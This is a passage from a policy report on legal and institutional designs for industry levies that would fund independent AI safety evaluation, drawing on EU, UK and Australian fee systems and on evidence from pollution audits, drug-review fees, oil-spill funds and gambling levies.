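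Today this rule is much weaker than it sounds. In 1920 the Court let North Dakota use taxes to set up a state-owned bank and flour mill, and it has usually deferred to legislatures about what counts as a public purpose. Preventing AI disasters would easily qualify as one. A private firm may even profit from the work, as contractors do when they build public roads.

State constitutions are often stricter. New York's provides that state money "shall not be given or loaned to or in aid of any private corporation". Illinois's allows public money to be used only for public purposes. These restrictions apply to levy money once it belongs to the state. Charities are not automatically exempt in New York, because a non-profit corporation is still a private corporation.

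But buying a service is different from making a gift, and New York's courts have read the ban narrowly. In *Bordeleau v. State of New York* (2011), the state's highest court upheld contracts to promote New York farm products, even though growers benefited. It also upheld economic development funding that reached private companies through public benefit corporations, which the government creates but which are legally separate from the state. New York could set up such a corporation to fund AI testing. A contract with clear obligations would still be safer, since a future court might read the ban more broadly.

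The US Constitution has no clause like New York's. Federal agencies use contracts to buy things for the government's own use and grants to support work that serves a public purpose, and Congress can authorise both for AI testing. (EU law has separate rules on state aid to companies.)

#### A non-profit evaluator

Suppose New York paid SecureBio $2 million to build a test of whether AI agents can help someone make a biological weapon. If the contract required a working test, a written method and a report by a fixed date, the state would be buying something valuable. It could publish the harmless parts and keep the dangerous ones in a secure facility.

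An unrestricted gift of $2 million to SecureBio would be much harder to defend in New York, even if SecureBio spent it well. Money for general running costs falls somewhere in between. An evaluator needs to pay its staff between projects, so the contract could pay for availability. For example, it could require a team of ten to start work within 48 hours of a serious incident. The state would then get something for its money even in a year with no incidents.

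#### A licensed for-profit IVO

An IVO that reviewed a developer's safety practices for a fixed fee would be an ordinary contractor. The payment would not be a gift just because the IVO made a profit, but it might be if the price were inflated. If three qualified firms offered to do a review for about $1.5 million and the fund paid $2.5 million to a fourth for the same work, a challenger could argue that the extra $1 million was a gift.

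Helping a new IVO get started is more difficult. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire one would begin only after a suitable organisation had a licence, which is a good argument for public support. But a $5 million grant for computers that the IVO's owners could later sell would look like aid to a private business. The fund could instead own the computers and lend them to any licensed IVO, or buy reviews in advance at a discount.

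#### A developer that wants a safety grant

Grants to developers are the least attractive use of the money, though they may often be legal. If five developers each paid $10 million and one of them received a $10 million grant, its competitors would in effect have paid for its research. A grant to improve security at a developer's own data centre would mostly benefit that developer, which might have done the work anyway.

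A public purpose would be easy to show, however, if the developer used the levy money to produce something that everyone can use. For example, it might adapt its internal monitoring software, publish the code and let competitors use it for free. The levy might then pay for something that no outside evaluator could build. Lawmakers should still exclude work that the law already requires, make the developer pay part of the cost, and keep its employees out of the funding decision. A developer's promise to "advance AI safety" would be a weak substitute for such obligations under Illinois's public-purpose rule or New York's gift ban.

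### A hypothetical AI evaluation fund

Suppose Congress created a $50 million fund, asked a new non-profit to run it, and designed the arrangement carelessly. The five largest developers would choose the directors, who would set each firm's payment, keep the money in the non-profit's bank account, fine late payers and award contracts to evaluators they liked. A developer that objected could compare the rate-setting to the coal law that the Court struck down in 1936, and the fines to those in horse racing. In Texas, a state fund like this would do badly on at least the questions about review and conflicts of interest. The contracts might serve a public purpose, but there would be little reason to trust the results.

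The same non-profit could do useful work if the law divided the tasks differently.

| Task | Who should do it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Commerce Department | A statutory list of risks and a published yearly plan |
| Estimating the cost | Non-profit administrator | Published figures that the department can change |
| Setting the rate | Commerce Department | Approval before any bill goes out, and a statutory cap |
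| Holding the money | Treasury | A separate account for purposes named in the statute |
| Punishing non-payment | Commerce Department and the courts | A hearing and a right of appeal |
| Choosing evaluators | Expert panel, with the department's approval | Open competition and conflict rules |
| Checking the accounts | An outside auditor and the Government Accountability Office | Published yearly audits |

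The department would need a few people who understand testing well enough to question the estimates. If the administrator asked for $12 million for a cyber test facility, an official should be able to tell whether $8 million would be enough. The Supreme Court did not require this much scrutiny in the telephone case, but developers are more likely to pay without suing if the department has checked the estimates.

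There may be few qualified bidders at first. For example, perhaps only two organisations could test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, and one might already work for the developer that made it. The panel could then award the contract without a full competition, publish its reasons and limit the contract to a year. Audits would have to cover the evaluators as well as the administrator, because a fund could keep accurate accounts and still pay for badly run tests.

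The conflict rules should bar panel members from holding shares in any developer or evaluator that the decision affects, and make them wait before taking a job with one. Developers could advise on whether a test works technically, but they should not vote on who gets a contract or be able to make a payment depend on the result.

A New York fund could divide the tasks the same way, with the Department of Financial Services in place of the Commerce Department. *Fink v. Cole* makes the department's control of the rate especially important, and the gift ban makes it important to write each award as a purchase of specific work. The legislature would also have to add testing to the duties the RAISE Act imposes.

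## How do the EU, the UK and Australia treat compulsory levies?

The EU, the UK and Australia all make some companies pay for their own regulators, but none of them appears to charge AI developers for shared safety testing. The closest equivalent is an EU fee on very large online platforms. The fee will also cover ChatGPT from 2027, although OpenAI will probably owe nothing.

### The EU's fee on very large platforms

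The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission supervises these services. The companies have no vote on the annual supervisory fee, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists among their duties, alongside risk assessments and independent audits.

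The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides the total in proportion to each service's monthly users in the EU. A service that the Act covers for only part of the year pays less. In simplified form:

fee before the cap = total cost × (users × days covered) ÷ (sum of users × days covered for all services)

The Commission then caps each provider's levy at 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. If the provider belongs to a group, the Commission uses the whole group's profit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the other providers cover any amount above the cap.

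Suppose supervision costs €60 million and three companies have 300 million, 200 million and 100 million users. Their fees start at €30 million, €20 million and €10 million. If the smallest company made a loss, its cap is zero. The other two then split its €10 million in proportion to their users, which raises their fees to €36 million and €24 million. If the second company made a profit of €44 billion, its cap is €22 million, so the largest company pays the remaining €38 million.

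A Meta spokesman complained that some companies pay nothing, leaving others with a disproportionate share of the levy, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024).

The sums are modest. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for its work in 2025. But the Commission hired staff later than planned and spent only €42.6 million, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It will put the €15.7 million surplus towards its costs for 2027. That treats payers better than New York did when it moved its insurers' surplus into the state's general fund.

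Most of the money pays for officials and computer systems, but some buys technical expertise. In 2025 the Commission spent €1 million of it on support from its own European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and about €3.5 million on nine contracts for outside help. A similar fee could pay for AI evaluators.

#### What ChatGPT will owe

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties are due to apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A service first counts towards the fee in the year its designation takes effect. For ChatGPT this will probably be 2027, when the Commission collects money for 2028.

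*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users, who are only part of ChatGPT's total audience. That many users would normally mean a substantial fee, but the fee is capped at 0.05% of profit and OpenAI loses money. Unless OpenAI reports a profit for 2026, Google, Meta and other profitable companies will pay for the supervision of ChatGPT.

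An AI levy should therefore not copy this cap. Several of the largest developers are unprofitable, so a profit-based limit would exempt some of the companies whose models most need testing. A revenue-based limit would not have this problem.

#### The Meta and TikTok judgments

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, which the Commission set in November 2023. The Commission doubted that companies counted their users consistently, so it made its own estimates using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached its method to each company's bill.

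In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures. The General Court rejected this argument and accepted a common method because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But it annulled the bill because the Commission had put the method in the wrong kind of legal document.

The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set out its detailed method in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) can block. The Commission's regulation named possible sources of user data but did not explain how to calculate user numbers. The Commission put the calculation in the bills instead, which avoided scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council. The court annulled Meta's bill for the same reason, according to the Court of Justice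 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on both judgments.

The General Court kept the bills in effect while the Commission corrected the method, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, so the companies did not get their money back straight away. The court found no error in the basic duty to pay, and worried that refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone.

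The court did not decide TikTok's objections to the cap or to the way the Commission passes unpaid amounts to other companies. *Meta and TikTok challenge tech fees in second highest EU court* (Foo, 2025) reports that, at the hearing, a Commission lawyer defended using group profit, arguing that the whole group's resources are available to pay the fee. The use of group profit matters for AI because a developer may be a small, unprofitable part of a very profitable group.

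The Commission appealed both judgments, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). The 12 months therefore cannot start until the appeals end. By March 2026, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had also sued, and there were eleven cases about the fee. Even so, every company had paid its 2025 bill on time, for a total of €54.8 million. In August, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that there was still no clear method for counting users.

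New York, whose RAISE Act also leaves the formula open, would be safer if it published a general rule before sending the first bills.

### Can the EU's AI Office charge developers?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises those models, and a 2026 amendment gave it new enforcement powers (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Commission can fine model developers for breaking the rules, but the Act does not appear to let the AI Office charge them an annual fee.

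Assessments of AI systems before they go on sale may be a narrow exception. The amended Article 75 covers them, according to a legislative alert from BILL, and the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have charged companies that applied for one. The fee would apply to certain high-risk products, such as some biometric identification systems, rather than to general-purpose models as such. It would pay for checking the applicant's own product, so it would do little to fund a public test suite.

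The EU AI Act establishes a scientific panel of independent experts, which could help with shared evaluation. Member States pay these experts when their national authorities use them.

When EU lawmakers want a power to charge fees, they usually write it into the law. For example, the EU's rules on derivatives require the European Banking Authority to charge annual fees to firms that use certain financial models it has approved, and a separate regulation sets out how to calculate them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing EMIR by specifying the method for the determination* (2026). The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of large technology companies, has no such fee, and the Commission had no plans to add one, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

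The EU would therefore probably have to amend the AI Act to charge model developers. Adding a fee to cover the AI Office's costs would be much easier than adding a tax on AI revenue. The EU can usually pass internal market rules by majority vote, but its treaties exclude tax measures from that procedure and generally require every government to agree to them.

### Binding farmers who did not join

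EU farm law can require businesses to help pay for an industry agreement they did not sign. Under Article 164 of Regulation 1308/2013, a recognised farm organisation can ask a Member State to make the organisation's rules binding on everyone in the same trade and area for a limited time. The organisation must normally represent at least two-thirds of the volume of production, trade or processing, or 60% for producer organisations in fruit and vegetables. An organisation made up only of producers must also include more than half of the producers concerned.

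The rules must serve a purpose listed in the Regulation, such as research, market reporting or environmental protection. They must not harm other businesses anywhere in the EU.

Under Article 165, if the work is in the general economic interest of the trade, the Member State may make outsiders that benefit from it pay all or part of what members pay. The contributions can cover only the direct costs of the work, so an organisation cannot use outsiders' money for its other activities. The government must consult the people affected, but outsiders have no veto.

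Both articles cover only farm products, so the EU would need a new law to do the same for AI. The voting problem would also return, because a two-thirds test that doesn't also require a majority of firms would let A and B, the two largest developers in the earlier example, ask a government to bind the other three. The government could refuse, but this gives small developers some protection only if officials judge the request on its merits.

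### When does levy money count as State aid?

EU law restricts State aid, which is government help to particular businesses from public resources. A Member State must usually notify the Commission before paying it, and a recipient may have to repay unlawful aid with interest. Two cases show that money can count as private even when the state forces companies to pay it.

In *Pearle* (2004), Dutch opticians objected to a compulsory charge that a public trade board collected for a joint advertising campaign. A private opticians' association had requested and planned the campaign. The Court of Justice found no State aid on those facts, because the board only passed the money to that commercial campaign and the government could not use the money for anything else.

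*Doux Élevage* (2013) concerned French turkey producers. Their trade organisation charged a levy on turkeys, and the French government extended it to non-members. Such payments are known in France as "compulsory voluntary contributions". The organisation spent the money on promotion, research and other shared work. The court again found no State aid, because the money was never available to the government and the government did not control how it was spent.

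An AI safety levy might not fit these cases. If the government chose which dangers to test for and approved each payment, the money would look much more like State resources. In *Vent de Colère*, later in 2013, the Court of Justice treated a French charge supporting wind farms as State resources. French law required electricity users to pay it, and a public financial institution managed the money.

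Close government supervision helps a levy survive legal challenges in the United States over delegating power to private bodies, but in the EU it makes the money more likely to count as State aid. I would still choose supervision, because State aid is often lawful if a government follows the procedure, and leaving developers in charge of their own evaluators would defeat much of the levy's purpose.

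A Member State can also avoid the State aid problem by buying tests through an open competition, because an evaluator that gets only the market price would normally receive no special advantage. A grant for general running costs would be harder to justify, as in New York. State aid rules apply to national governments, so a contract the Commission funded and awarded itself would not normally be covered.

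### Ofcom's online-safety fees

Under British law, the government may not take money without Parliament's permission. In 1919 the Food Controller, a minister with wide powers over food supplies, gave a dairy company a licence to buy milk on condition that it paid two pence a gallon. The courts held in *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies* (1922) that the charge was illegal, even though the company had agreed to it. Under the same rule, Britain's AI Security Institute could not make developers pay for testing just by adding a charge to an agreement they felt unable to refuse.

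Parliament did give this permission to Ofcom, the communications regulator, in the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom charges providers of services that the Act covers, such as social networks and search engines, if their qualifying worldwide revenue is at least £250 million. Providers with less than £10 million in UK revenue are exempt.

Qualifying revenue is what a company earns worldwide from the regulated parts of its services. Ofcom divides its costs by the payers' total qualifying revenue to get the percentage each company pays. If Ofcom had to recover £80 million from companies with £400 billion in qualifying revenue, the rate would be 0.02%, and a company with £5 billion would pay £1 million. The first charging year began in April 2026, with the first invoices planned for later that year.

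Unlike the EU's fee, the UK's is based on revenue, so a company that makes a loss still has to pay. Ofcom told AI companies in 2024 that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. If its search revenue is high enough, OpenAI could owe a fee in the UK while paying nothing in the EU.

The apportionment rule would make a levy on worldwide revenue legally risky for an American state, but the UK can base its own fee on it. If many countries did this, a developer could pay several regulators on the same sales. At 0.02% this hardly matters, but a levy for expensive test facilities might need a higher rate.

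There appears to be no official British proposal to charge AI developers for the AI Security Institute or any other shared testing. Ofcom's fees pay for enforcing online-safety law, and Ofcom could not simply spend them on testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge. But Parliament could create a separate AI levy, just as it allowed ministers to create one for gambling. Parliament would not need developers' consent, and a private evaluator could receive the money under a contract or a lawful grant.

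### Why Australia passes two Acts for one levy

Section 55 of Australia's Constitution says that a law imposing taxation may deal only with taxation. The Senate cannot amend a tax bill, so without this rule the House of Representatives could add unrelated measures to one and force the Senate to accept or reject the whole package. A levy therefore usually needs two Acts, a short one that imposes it and another that covers matters such as collection and spending.

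In Australia, a law that imposes a tax must deal only with taxation, even if it calls the tax a fee. The government once added an immigration clearance fee to the Migration Act and made airlines collect it from passengers. In *Air Caledonie v Commonwealth* (1988), the High Court held that the fee was a tax, partly because Australian citizens had a right to come home and were not buying a service. The fee was invalid because the Migration Act also dealt with many other things.

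The rule still applies if the money goes to a private organisation. In *Australian Tape Manufacturers Association v Commonwealth* (1993), the High Court considered a charge on blank tapes, which was paid to a private society to compensate copyright owners for home copying. By four votes to three, it held that the charge was a tax and struck it down, because Parliament had put it in a law about copyright. An AI levy paid directly to a private evaluation fund could fail for the same reason, unless Parliament imposed it in a separate taxing Act.

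#### How ASIC recovers its costs

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, uses this two-Act arrangement. Since 2017, one Act has imposed a levy on the businesses ASIC regulates and another has governed its collection. After each year, ASIC works out what it spent on each part of the industry and bills the businesses in that part. Some pay a flat amount and others pay more if they are larger, but none of them vote on the levy.

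Billing after the year ends avoids the EU's problem of charging for staff who have not yet arrived, but businesses cannot be sure what they will owe. The levy on financial advisers rose sharply as many left the profession and the rest shared the costs. In 2021 the government temporarily cut it to A$1,142 per adviser. If five AI developers split a fixed $50 million cost equally and one stopped training large models, each remaining developer's bill would rise from $10 million to $12.5 million.

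#### How farmers approve research levies

Australian farm levies give the payers more influence. An industry body normally proposes a levy, consults the farmers who would pay and shows that most of them support it, often through a ballot. Under government guidelines, it should also show a market failure, such as free-riding on research. Opponents can put their case to officials. The agriculture minister then decides and does not have to follow the vote, whereas producers in an American checkoff can end the levy by vote.

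Wool growers have voted on their levy rate, with zero as one of the options. They get votes in proportion to the levy they pay, so large producers have more influence.

The money goes to research and development corporations. Some are government bodies, but others, such as Australian Wool Innovation and Meat & Livestock Australia, are industry-owned companies. Their agreements with the government restrict what they can spend levy money on. The government also matches much of their research spending, generally up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's production. Taxpayers therefore pay for part of the benefit that reaches people outside the industry.

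### Compulsion, dissent and private recipients

| System | What makes companies pay? | What can a dissenting firm do? | Can a private organisation get the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform fee | An EU law and a detailed regulation | Comment on its bill, then sue | Yes, as a contractor |
| EU farm contributions | A Member State's decision to extend an agreement | Object during consultation or sue, but not opt out | Yes, the farm organisation receives it directly |
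| Ofcom's fees | An Act of Parliament | Challenge the charge, but not vote | Yes, as a contractor |
| ASIC's levy | A separate taxing Act | Challenge the charge, but not vote | Yes, as a contractor |
| Australian farm levies | A taxing Act and a minister's decision | Usually vote, then object to the minister | Yes, under a funding agreement |

The levy systems in the EU, the UK and Australia can all make a company pay even if it refuses to consent. They differ mainly in who has to approve the levy and how closely the government controls the money.

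The Australian farm system is the most useful model for an AI research fund, because it combines industry money with public money and lets a private organisation do the work. Its voting rules would suit AI less well, because giving firms votes in proportion to their payments would again favour A and B. The minister could reject the result of a vote, but would need independent advice on whether the proposed tests were useful or merely suited the largest firms.

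Ofcom's model is better for testing that developers may dislike. Parliament sets the purpose, the regulator decides what work to do, and companies pay according to revenue, whether or not they make a profit. A British AI levy on that model would need a new Act that made testing one of the regulator's duties and let it pay outside evaluators from the proceeds.

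## Have levies and pooled payment improved safety in other industries?

One good experiment supports pooled payment. In India, factory auditors became far more honest when a central pool paid them and other experts re-checked their work, and the worst polluters then polluted less. The evidence on levies is weaker. They have raised a lot of money for drug reviews, oil spills and gambling treatment, but it is much harder to show that the money made anyone safer. America's nuclear operators built a widely respected safety body without a levy.

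### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as large AI developers will do in Illinois. The scheme had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

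The safeguards did little. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but three visits and the laboratory tests could cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant. At those prices, some auditors probably did not take the measurements at all.

In 2009 the state's pollution regulator agreed to try something else. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

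1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

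Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
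|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

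Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives a single figure of 28% for both, which makes this difference easy to miss.

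The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was only slightly above.

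#### Why nobody knows what pooling did by itself

The factories in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't show their separate effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but factories could still choose them, lenient auditors would still win more work. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra money and make up the numbers as before.

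Weaker evidence suggests that checking auditors' work mattered. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the first year. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that their work there might be checked too. Neither comparison was randomised, and neither shows whether pooling payments helped.

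The researchers raised the money for the study, so the pool was not a levy either, and factories in the reformed group had no bill to resist. Gujarat adopted a statewide version in 2015. Factories pay for these audits, but software assigns the auditors and the price is fixed, so factories control neither. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, academic experts re-check the auditors' work. The 80% figure comes from the experiment, not from the statewide scheme.

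### Could AI evaluators work the same way?

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund, which would also use pooled payment. But their plan includes no routine re-checks, and the experiment gives little reason to think pooling would work as well without them.

The small number of AI evaluators is a problem for random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, a developer will soon have worked with all of them, and each will expect to work with that developer again. Random assignment would still stop the developer from rehiring only the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. This would suit AI evaluators, who may need months to understand a developer's systems.

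AI evaluations might be easier to re-check than factory pollution readings. Pollution changes from day to day, so two people can honestly report different readings. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second team can test it under the same conditions. If an evaluator ran 500 tasks, the second team could repeat 100 of them, several times each to allow for randomness in the model's answers. Overall results from five developers would be too few to show which evaluators were lenient, but hundreds of repeated tasks might be enough.

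The accuracy bonus would work poorly for AI evaluation. The limit for airborne particles was fixed at 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everyone measured them the same way. AI evaluators keep inventing new tests because the old ones become inadequate as models improve. Suppose one evaluator found a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, and the second team, using standard methods, did not. The better evaluator would lose a bonus based on agreement. A fund could pay for accuracy on routine tests and separately reward evaluators for finding new dangers that other teams can confirm.

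Secrecy also gives developers ways to cheat. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls just for the day. A developer could give evaluators a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. Evaluators would need the right to compare the two versions, which pooled payment does not give them.

Honest reports helped in Gujarat because the regulator already punished serious violations. New York's RAISE Act does not require a model to pass any test. If evaluators found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway, the fund would have achieved little beyond an accurate warning. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would be closer to the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off a factory's electricity.

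Some AI developers would also have to accept that there is a problem with their evaluators. 3ie attributes the reform partly to broad agreement among factories, auditors and other groups that the old audits weren't working. AI developers have shown no such agreement.

### Drug-review fees and the deadlines that came with them

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies would pay fees so the agency could hire more staff, and in return the agency would work to deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

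The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees became a large part of the agency's income, and in 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs.

Whether faster drug reviews harmed patients is disputed. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later got a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226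 others.

The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five severe warnings, but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. With so few drugs, a few errors in one group could make the difference look much larger or smaller.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered a longer period in a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and again linked these approvals to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggest that reviewers short of time may neglect final steps such as agreeing on the label and deciding how to manage known risks.

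In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. For example, a drug with a difficult safety question probably takes longer to review, so it may be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later, even if the deadline does no harm. When they corrected for such problems, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so both sides were defending their own work.

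The evidence that deadlines affect the timing of officials' decisions is fairly convincing, but whether they made drugs more dangerous is not settled. Faster approval also helps patients who need a new drug, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could have done more good than harm.

#### What AI developers might ask for in return

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so it benefits from paying for a faster decision. Most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval, so they would get much less from paying a testing fee and might ask for something else in return, such as protection from lawsuits.

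If a law required approval before release, developers would probably press for much shorter deadlines than drug companies accepted, because a model could be out of date by the end of a ten-month review. The FRONTIER Act already shows this pressure for speed, since it would give its licensed private reviewers only a week to judge a developer's plan for fixing a problem.

If an evaluator with 30 days to test a model finds on day 28 that it might help someone design a dangerous virus, the evaluator should be able to take more time without losing income. A law could allow this by fixing the levy in advance, regardless of how many reviews finish on time, and by requiring the evaluator to publish a reason for each delay. Congress has had to renew the drug fees periodically, including in 1997, 2002 and 2007, and each renewal gives drug companies another chance to bargain over deadlines. A permanent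 AI levy would give developers fewer such chances.

The FDA's experience with secrecy is more encouraging. Its reviewers routinely handle confidential data from competing companies, which keep applying because they want to sell their drugs. AI evaluators could work under similar rules, though their mistakes would be harder to correct. The FDA can order warnings or take a drug off the market after problems appear, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

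### Oil spills and toxic waste

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a better comparison for an AI incident service than the drug fees, because it pays for the response to an accident rather than for checks before a product goes on sale. It gives the federal government money to start work on a spill immediately and compensates people for some kinds of damage. Most of its income has come from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of domestic crude oil and imported petroleum.

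A small tax can build up a large reserve. The balance of the US fund for oil spills grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, mainly because of the tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The fund grew by an average of about $500 million a year.

These figures don't show that the tax prevented any spills, and Trout's objection to flat-rate funds is a reason to doubt that it did. But the tax works well for a narrower purpose, which is letting officials start cleaning up before anyone has worked out who should pay.

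A pooled fund would have been useful after the Hugging Face breach, before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It could have paid outside investigators from the first day and tried to recover the money from OpenAI later.

An emergency fund is only useful if there are qualified people to hire. The US Coast Guard already had ships and trained crews that could respond to oil spills. There is no equivalent for AI incidents, and even a $9 billion fund could not create an experienced team during an emergency. An AI levy should therefore pay for permanent staff and regular exercises before it saves for a disaster.

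#### When the tax stops

Congress has repeatedly let the oil-spill tax expire. The tax stopped in 1994, returned in 2006, stopped again in 2018 and returned in 2020, according to The Tax Adviser. The latest lapse began on 1 January 2026. The US tax authority, the IRS, confirmed that oil companies would pay 18 cents a barrel in 2026, for a separate fund called Superfund, instead of the 27 cents they would have paid for both funds.

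The oil-spill fund can keep operating for years on its $9.6 billion. An AI test centre would spend most of its income on salaries and computers, so even a one-year gap in levy income could force it to close or lay off people who would be hard to replace. A levy without an expiry date would be safer. If the levy must expire, the law could require the centre to build a reserve of, say, 18 months' spending.

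Superfund shows what can happen without a large enough reserve. It pays to clean up land contaminated with hazardous chemicals when officials can't find the polluter or the polluter can't afford the work. Its special taxes on industry lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress did not restore them until the 2020s. Clean-ups continued, but general taxpayers covered more of the cost and the program had to compete with other federal spending. Progress later slowed. The lapse was probably not the only cause, because many of the remaining sites were larger and more difficult, and Congress could have appropriated more money.

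AI could have its own equivalent of abandoned sites. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then goes bankrupt, copies will keep running, but the company will no longer exist to answer reports or write fixes. A levy could pay someone else to do this work, which is one of the better arguments for charging the whole industry rather than only the developer that caused the problem.

Neither fund could cover the largest disasters. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP more than $60 billion, several times the oil fund's 2024 balance. The response worked financially because BP could afford to pay, but an AI developer might not be able to. To raise $60 billion, a levy would have to take $1.2 billion a year from each of five developers for ten years. A much more realistic AI fund would pay for the first days of a response and leave compensation to liability law and insurance.

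### Britain's gambling levy

The gambling industry has tried both voluntary and compulsory payment. British licence rules used to require gambling companies to contribute each year to research, prevention and treatment of gambling-related harm, but let them decide how much. These contributions came to about £50 million in 2023-24, according to the trade publication Public Gaming.

A statutory levy replaced this arrangement on 6 April 2025. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects it under the government's direction. Each September the Commission bills companies based on what they did in the previous financial year. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). About 83% came from online and other remote gambling companies.

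Voluntary payments no longer count towards what a company owes, so the levy mostly replaced them. It therefore probably increased funding by about £70 million rather than £120 million, which is still far more than the old system raised.

Half of the money goes to treatment, through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and 30% goes to prevention. The remaining 20% goes to UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, for a programme on gambling, with a small part of that share passed to the Gambling Commission for its own research. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) described the research as independently commissioned, which means the industry pays for studies of its own harms but doesn't choose who carries them out.

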